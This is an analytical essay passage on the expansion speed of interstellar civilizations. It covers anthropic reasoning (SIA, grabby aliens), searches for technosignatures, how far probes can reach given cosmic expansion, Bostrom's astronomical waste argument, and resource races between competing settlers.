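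Both groups also assume that all civilizations expand at the same speed. Hanson and colleagues expect competition to push everyone towards a common speed, and Olson argues that technical difficulty rises so steeply near c that every civilization will face a similar limit. But the probe designs in the previous section range from 0.5c to 0.99c, and over that range the share of the past volume that could hold visible origins falls from 87.5% to 3%. A range of speeds that seems narrow in engineering terms can therefore still produce very different shares. Olson also concedes that a mixture of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could change the results substantially.

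Other critics object to assuming that we live at a typical time. Olson (2020) acknowledges this criticism in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* and tries a different rule that avoids the assumption.

### Why the self-indication assumption favors low speeds

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers in our situation they predict. A higher appearance rate means more civilizations like ours, until expanding ones leave too little room for new ones to arise. For an expansion speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, Olson finds that the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible is 1 − v³, and the expected number visible is 1/v³ − 1. At 0.5c we should expect to see seven, and at 0.9c about 0.4.

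Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, then treated the speed itself as unknown. The number of civilizations like ours arising today is proportional to α times the unoccupied fraction of space. They assume we have almost no idea what α is, so they give equal weight to each order of magnitude, which means a weight proportional to 1/α. Adding up over all possible rates gives

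∫ α exp(−αv³s) × (1/α) dα = 1/(v³s)

Slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours, so the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it more probable. If P(v) is the prior probability of each speed v, the updated probability is proportional to P(v)/v³. Even odds between 0.1c and 0.9c become 99.9% for 0.1c. If the prior is only 1% for 0.1c and 99% for 0.9c, the probability of 0.1c still rises to 88%.

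The size of the shift depends on how common expanding civilizations might be. If someone is already confident that they arise much less often than once per billion years in a sphere about six billion light-years in radius, the shift almost disappears. Civilizations that rare would leave nearly all of space empty today, no matter how fast they expanded.

A search that finds nothing counts against slow expansion, because slow civilizations would be more numerous and easier to see. If F is the share of visible civilizations that the search would have detected, the credence becomes

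P(v) / (v³ + F(1 − v³))

again rescaled. Starting from even odds between 0.1c and 0.9c, the results are:

| Share the search would have detected (F) | Credence in 0.1c after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even a perfect search only restores the original odds. The chance that nobody has reached us is exp(−αv³s), and the chance that nobody is visible on the way is exp(−α(1 − v³)s). Multiplied together, these give exp(−αs), which does not contain v. Under the SIA, both facts count as evidence, and their effects on the speed cancel. Hanson and colleagues instead use our date to set how full the universe is, and then ask which speeds would hide the other civilizations from us. The two approaches therefore disagree whatever the value of F:

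| | Almost every expander would be noticed | Almost none would be noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Our date is a random draw | High speeds favored | No evidence about speed |
| SIA | Original odds unchanged | Low speeds strongly favored |

Neither rule is secure. Self-sampling requires choosing which observers count as our kind, and Olson's version also requires a forecast of how often life will arise in the distant future. Olson calls the SIA the weakest link in the 2020 argument. Its conclusions hardly depend on the cosmology or on the initial range of α, which Olson takes as a sign of how much the SIA assumes. In a well-known thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" who follows the SIA keeps betting on a universe full of observers even as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

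Olson and Ord suggest testing the SIA against technology. If it is right, the highest practical speed for long missions should turn out surprisingly low, and Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed for 0.2c, should meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. Starshot has stalled, but its need for much larger lasers and sails was foreseeable from the start and is weak evidence of what a mature civilization could do.

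### What searches could have detected

Olson and Ord leave the present value of F open. Several teams have looked for galaxies whose inhabitants capture much of the starlight, which would make the galaxies unusually dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews these searches and reports no promising candidates. The largest search that Olson cited in 2015 used infrared data on about 100,000 nearby galaxies.

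Olson's 2015 results allow a rough estimate of how much such a search would miss. At 0.1c, if our date is average, there should be 35 visible civilizations, only one of them with territory within a billion light-years. A complete search to that distance would therefore find about 3% of them. Using Kipping's figure for galaxy density, that sphere contains over a million galaxies, so a search of 100,000 would cover only part of it. F is therefore probably below 0.03, and under the SIA the credence in 0.1c stays above 96%.

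F could be much higher if alien regions would stand out in ordinary astronomical images. Vidal and colleagues describe Olson's typical case as a patch at least ten times as wide as the full moon, about a billion light-years away. Hanson and colleagues assume that we would already have noticed anything like this, which effectively sets F close to 1. That assumption would be reasonable if every galaxy in the patch had lost most of its visible light, but it is much less certain if the settlers use only a small part of each galaxy.

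### Slow and quiet expansion

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that advanced civilizations would expand inconspicuously, sending small automated probes to preserve knowledge and living things and to guard against disaster at home. These probes would limit how much they copy themselves, stay dormant for long periods and leave most starlight alone. A 10 kg probe at 0.01c has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could travel the width of the Milky Way in ten million years. Ivliev chose speeds of 0.01c to 0.1c as cautious examples, so the paper shows that slow expansion could be worthwhile, but not that faster expansion is unlikely. It objects to the grabby model because an empty sky is weak evidence against expansion that would be hard to see.

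Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021 that if alien regions look only slightly different, the empty sky no longer limits the speed. The rest of their model would still hold as long as we would notice being inside such a region. We might not notice being inside a region settled by Ivliev's probes, because they would avoid disturbing living worlds. Civilizations like ours could then arise inside settled space, and neither of Olson's formulas would apply. Ivliev nevertheless suspects that no such civilization arose near enough to reach us, since nobody has found alien artifacts in the Solar System, though few people have looked for them.

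Olson finds the idea of invisible expansion unconvincing because, he argues, collecting starlight takes no especially exotic technology and life tends to evolve towards using more energy. Hanson's 1998 model casts some doubt on this argument. In that model, the leading settlers may leave starlight unused, and anyone who collects it later might arrive long after the front has passed.

Astronomers could look for this kind of expansion. Hanson and colleagues predict that if settled regions differ only slightly from their surroundings, the boundaries between them would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. They predict more arcs if expansion is slow.

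## How speed affects the value of the long-run future

The faster our descendants' front expands, the more galaxies they could ever settle. The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies keep passing out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that light leaving Earth today could reach fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can see.

### How far each speed reaches

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes that leave today and coast until they brake at their destination could reach 1.16 × 10⁸ galaxies at 0.5c, 7.62 × 10⁸ at 0.8c and 4.13 × 10⁹ at 0.99c. Roughly doubling the speed from 0.5c to 0.99c multiplies the number of galaxies by about 36, compared with only eight if the distance reached were proportional to speed.

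The difference arises because coasting probes slow down relative to the galaxies around them. As a probe flies outward, it reaches galaxies that are already receding from its launch site in the same direction, so it passes them more and more slowly. Its momentum relative to nearby galaxies is inversely proportional to the distances between galaxies, which grow as the universe expands. Once those distances have doubled, a probe launched at 0.5c has lost almost half its speed, but one launched at 0.99c still travels at 0.96c because it started with about 12 times as much momentum per kilogram.

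Stopping to re-accelerate avoids most of this loss. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which one stop every billion years raises the reach at 0.5c from 1.24 to 2.31 gigaparsecs, or from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light-years. A craft that never slowed would reach 2.36 gigaparsecs. The stops increase the accessible volume about six and a half times, so a civilization traveling at 0.5c with stops reaches about as many galaxies as one that coasts at 0.8c. The stops require few resources, since settlers at each one need to relaunch only one probe, plus spares to cover expected losses.

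The last two columns below show Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts, scaled up on the assumption that a front keeps its speed relative to the galaxies around it.

| Speed | Reach when coasting | Galaxies when coasting | Reach at constant speed | Galaxies at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 7.7 billion light-years | about 800 million |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 12.3 billion light-years | about 3.2 billion |
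| 0.99c | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 15.2 billion light-years | about 6.1 billion |

The volume that a front moving at a constant speed v can reach is proportional to v³, so a front at 0.1c could reach a thousandth of the volume that light can. Ord expects real fronts to follow this rule closely because pauses matter little on flights between galaxies. The rule becomes unreliable below about 0.02c, where the reach is so short that the local arrangement of galaxies matters. Below about 0.002c, a craft leaving from Earth's position could not escape the Milky Way without further help.

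### The cost of starting late

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If a computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. With ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulated minds, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

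Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, would lose all of that time. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years.

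The argument depends on future lives being worth living and on a moral view that adds up welfare across people, without counting a person's welfare for less because many others are happy or because that person lives later. Bostrom allows some departure from these conditions, as long as a significant part of what matters still adds up this way. The moral view need not be hedonistic, and could also value relationships, character or beauty.

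The answer is different on a person-affecting view, which holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to use the resources of space, extinction is terrible mainly because it cuts short billions of existing lives, and preventing it competes with relieving poverty and disease. If some people might survive that long, their prospects depend on both safety and rapid technological progress, which Bostrom thinks a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance. Those people would still benefit mainly from colonization starting early, since nearby stars could supply them long before a front reached distant galaxies.

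According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, the phrase now usually refers to the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than late expansion. This usage fits the conclusion of Bostrom's paper, which refers to delay in its title but concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

### Delay against speed

Bostrom's calculation concerns time lost in places that settlers eventually reach. Delay also removes places from the map, and this loss can be compared directly with the loss from a slower front. Let R be the farthest comoving distance that light leaving now could ever cover. A front at constant speed v, as a fraction of c, can settle a volume proportional to (vR)³. R currently shrinks by about one light-year per year, so for small changes

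share of volume lost ≈ 3 × (fractional loss of speed + years of delay / R)

Sandberg uses a limit of 4.71 gigaparsecs, or about 15.4 billion light-years. With that limit, a year's delay loses 3 / 15.4 billion of the volume, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁰, whatever the front's speed. A front that is 1% slower loses about 3% of the volume, the same loss as starting about 150 million years later.

Ord gets nearly the same result from newer cosmological data, with a limit of 16.5 billion light-years. By his figures, the accessible volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, and travelling 1% slower loses as much volume as a delay of about 165 million years. He counts about 20 billion galaxies within the limit, so a year's delay loses about three. A delay of a million years loses 0.02% of them, 100 million years loses 2%, and a billion years loses about 20%. These proportions barely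 change for speeds between 0.02c and c.

Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, the project safer or the eventual civilization better by one part in five billion. For speed, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume depends on the cube of speed. On this measure, raising the odds of success by one percentage point is worth at least 50 million years of delay, which strengthens Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of haste.

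Waiting for a faster probe can also bring an earlier arrival. Sandberg compares a probe that leaves now at speed v₁ with one that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later probe arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

For a star 10 light-years away, doubling the speed from 0.1c to 0.2c is worth a wait of up to 50 years. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, an improvement from 0.5c to 0.51c is worth a wait of up to 39 million years. Small gains in speed justify very long waits before intergalactic trips, but only while technology is still improving.

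The value of reaching a galaxy early depends on how settlers use it. If they rely on starlight, they lose the light emitted before they arrive. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. Settlers who could use that energy would lose little by arriving late. Sandberg argues that most of the value lies in the far future, when a colder universe would allow much more computation for the same energy. Using resources too early could reduce the amount of computation by a factor of 10³⁰. Ord notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned this argument. If Sandberg's argument holds, front speed matters mostly because it determines which galaxies settlers can reach.

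The limit depends on dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Dark energy is constant in the standard cosmological model, and Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements supported this to within about 10%. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no fixed limit, and even a slow front could eventually reach any galaxy. If it grew stronger, the expansion of the universe might tear galaxies apart within a finite time, and speed would matter more.

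### When others want the same galaxies

The discussion so far assumes that a galaxy our descendants fail to reach stays empty. If another civilization would settle it, the loss is the difference in value between what our descendants would have done there and what the other civilization does. That loss could be zero if the other civilization has equally good aims, or could exceed the value our descendants would have created there if it fills the galaxy with suffering.

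Rivals also make relative speed matter instead of absolute speed. Suppose two civilizations start at the same time, a billion light-years apart, and both expand at 0.5c. Ignoring the expansion of space, they meet halfway. If both become 1% faster, they still meet halfway. If only one does, the boundary moves 2.5 million light-years in its favour. Starting ten million years late would cancel that gain, compared with 150 million years if there were no rival. A delay of a century would still move the boundary by only 25 light-years.

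In the grabby model, competition limits each civilization to between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, fewer than it could reach even with probes coasting at 0.5c. Neighbours would then limit our descendants' territory long before cosmic expansion did. Sandberg suggests that a civilization expecting rivals should aim mainly at galaxies about as far away as the typical distance at which expanding civilizations meet. There are few galaxies much closer, and others will probably have taken those much farther away.

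A race between groups from the same planet is much tighter, because they start from the same place at nearly the same time. Sandberg considers two groups that can see each other's actions. The group with more resources can send a probe to every target its rival chooses and use extra energy to get there first. The poorer group might concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one can do the same. The poorer group therefore does best by hiding its plans or leaving early in secret. If both groups reach the highest speed that dust allows, extra energy no longer helps, and they may gamble on large numbers of unreliable probes.

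The richer group can still lose through bad strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, it holds 80% of a solar system's resources and launches at once for a target 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years at 0.83c. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If it first spends some decades gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch a faster fleet and arrive after 214 years. This works only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years, because a shorter period brings in too few resources and a longer one gives the richer group too large a head start.

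Sandberg assumes that whoever settles a site keeps it, since defenders could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. A lead can also become permanent without any defence. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group fleeing fast enough towards the edge of the reachable universe could permanently escape any pursuer. A ruling group that wanted to prevent this might have to settle most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the territory.

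### What a race would consume

In Hanson's selection model, settlers may spend each site's resources on reaching the next one. If they must do so to keep up with rivals, a civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives must either fall behind or use up most of the resources that could have supported those lives.

Such a civilization can avoid this choice if it can expand first and pursue its aims later. Its probes would copy the fastest expansion strategy until they had claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start creating good lives. They would have to carry instructions for this second stage, but they would already need vast amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing. If the extra instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which would matter less than chance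 differences in routes and collisions. Even that lag would eventually decide the race if it could go on forever, but cosmic expansion would put the remaining galaxies out of reach first.

This plan requires probes to preserve their aims through many copies. Error-correcting codes make that much easier for machines than for living things, but the codes cannot fix aims that the designers specified badly. Settlers must also be able to defend their sites once they stop racing. The plan makes the welfare-minded competitive, but the race would still consume a lot of resources, because they would use as much as everyone else until the end approached.

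Participants in a recent online discussion disagreed about how many resources a race near lightspeed would use. Some argued that it could use up most of those available, because the energy a probe needs grows without limit as its speed approaches c. Others replied that the benefit of going faster shrinks too quickly for this to matter. If speed is the only consideration, the arithmetic supports the reply. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the launch energy and saves nine million years on a trip of a billion light-years. Going to 0.9999c more than triples the energy again but saves only another 0.9 million years.

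An expanding civilization would have enough resources to launch even extremely fast probes, though heat and dust would destroy an ordinary probe at much lower speeds. To arrive within a year of light over that distance, a probe would need a Lorentz factor of about 22,000, which would require converting 22 tonnes of matter into energy for every kilogram launched. If the probe braked with a perfect rocket, the total would rise to about a million tonnes per kilogram delivered, roughly the mass of a small asteroid. Sandberg likewise finds that powering the fastest practical expansion would take a very small fraction of the resources it could reach.

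Sending more ships could cost far more than sending faster ones. One participant in the discussion offered a simple model in which two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each spends an amount c of its own resources, measured in galaxies, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of total spending:

payoff to A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

Here c stands for a group's spending, not the speed of light. Each group does best to spend until the last unit spent wins back exactly one unit, which happens at c = 0.25. Both groups then spend half of what they own, split the new galaxy equally, and end up with 0.75 galaxies each, instead of the full galaxy each would have had if they had agreed to share. In the same model, ten equal groups would together spend 90% of the first galaxy.

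The model assumes that using more resources always wins more territory. This is plausible if colonists fight over each new site or probes often fail, but much less so if a few reliable probes can secure a galaxy for whoever arrives first. Another participant, who had once thought Hanson probably right, now gave about a 30% chance that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would waste most of its resources, and noted that Hanson's papers contain no estimate of the share lost. Racers might use only the starlight emitted during the race, which could be less than a millionth of the total. Sandberg also warns against treating expansion that uses few resources as harmless, because groups that lose contact can no longer enforce rules against later waste or conflict.

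### Good and bad outcomes

Speed determines how much of the universe a civilization fills, but not whether the result is good. If u is the average value of a settled galaxy and v is the speed of the front, the total value is proportional to u × v³. Doubling the speed multiplies the total by eight whether u is positive or negative, so a faster front makes a bad future worse. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of a bad future by assuming that advanced settlers could at least make their lives worth living. Probes might also be able to suffer. If so, a race that launched huge numbers of them and lost most could do harm before any settlement began.

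Suppose there is a 90% chance that settled galaxies are good and a 10% chance that they are equally bad. The expected value per galaxy is then 0.8 of what it would be if success were certain. Raising the chance of a good outcome to 91% increases that to 0.82, a gain of 2.5%. Expanding 0.8% faster would produce the same gain, as would starting about 130 million years earlier. Delaying the start to get the founders' aims right therefore loses little expected value, unless a rival uses that time to get ahead.

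Ord adds that a civilization's values could drift over billions of years until its original aims fail. In about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have cut every group of galaxies off from the others. After that, other groups can no longer correct a settlement that has gone wrong, but its troubles can no longer spread to them either.

All of these calculations also assume that value grows in proportion to resources. Many people would reject this, some because they value variety and expect later galaxies to add less of it. If value grew only with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, going from 116 million to 4.13 billion would increase total value by 19% instead of multiplying it by 36. Front speed would then matter far less, but extinction would still eliminate all of this value.

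Value could also grow faster than resources, if one enormous project were worth more than many separate ones. Reachable galaxies would then not all count equally, because matter from beyond half of light's maximum reach could never be brought back to a common site. A generous upper limit on the number of galaxies whose matter could be gathered this way is about two billion of Ord's 20 billion.
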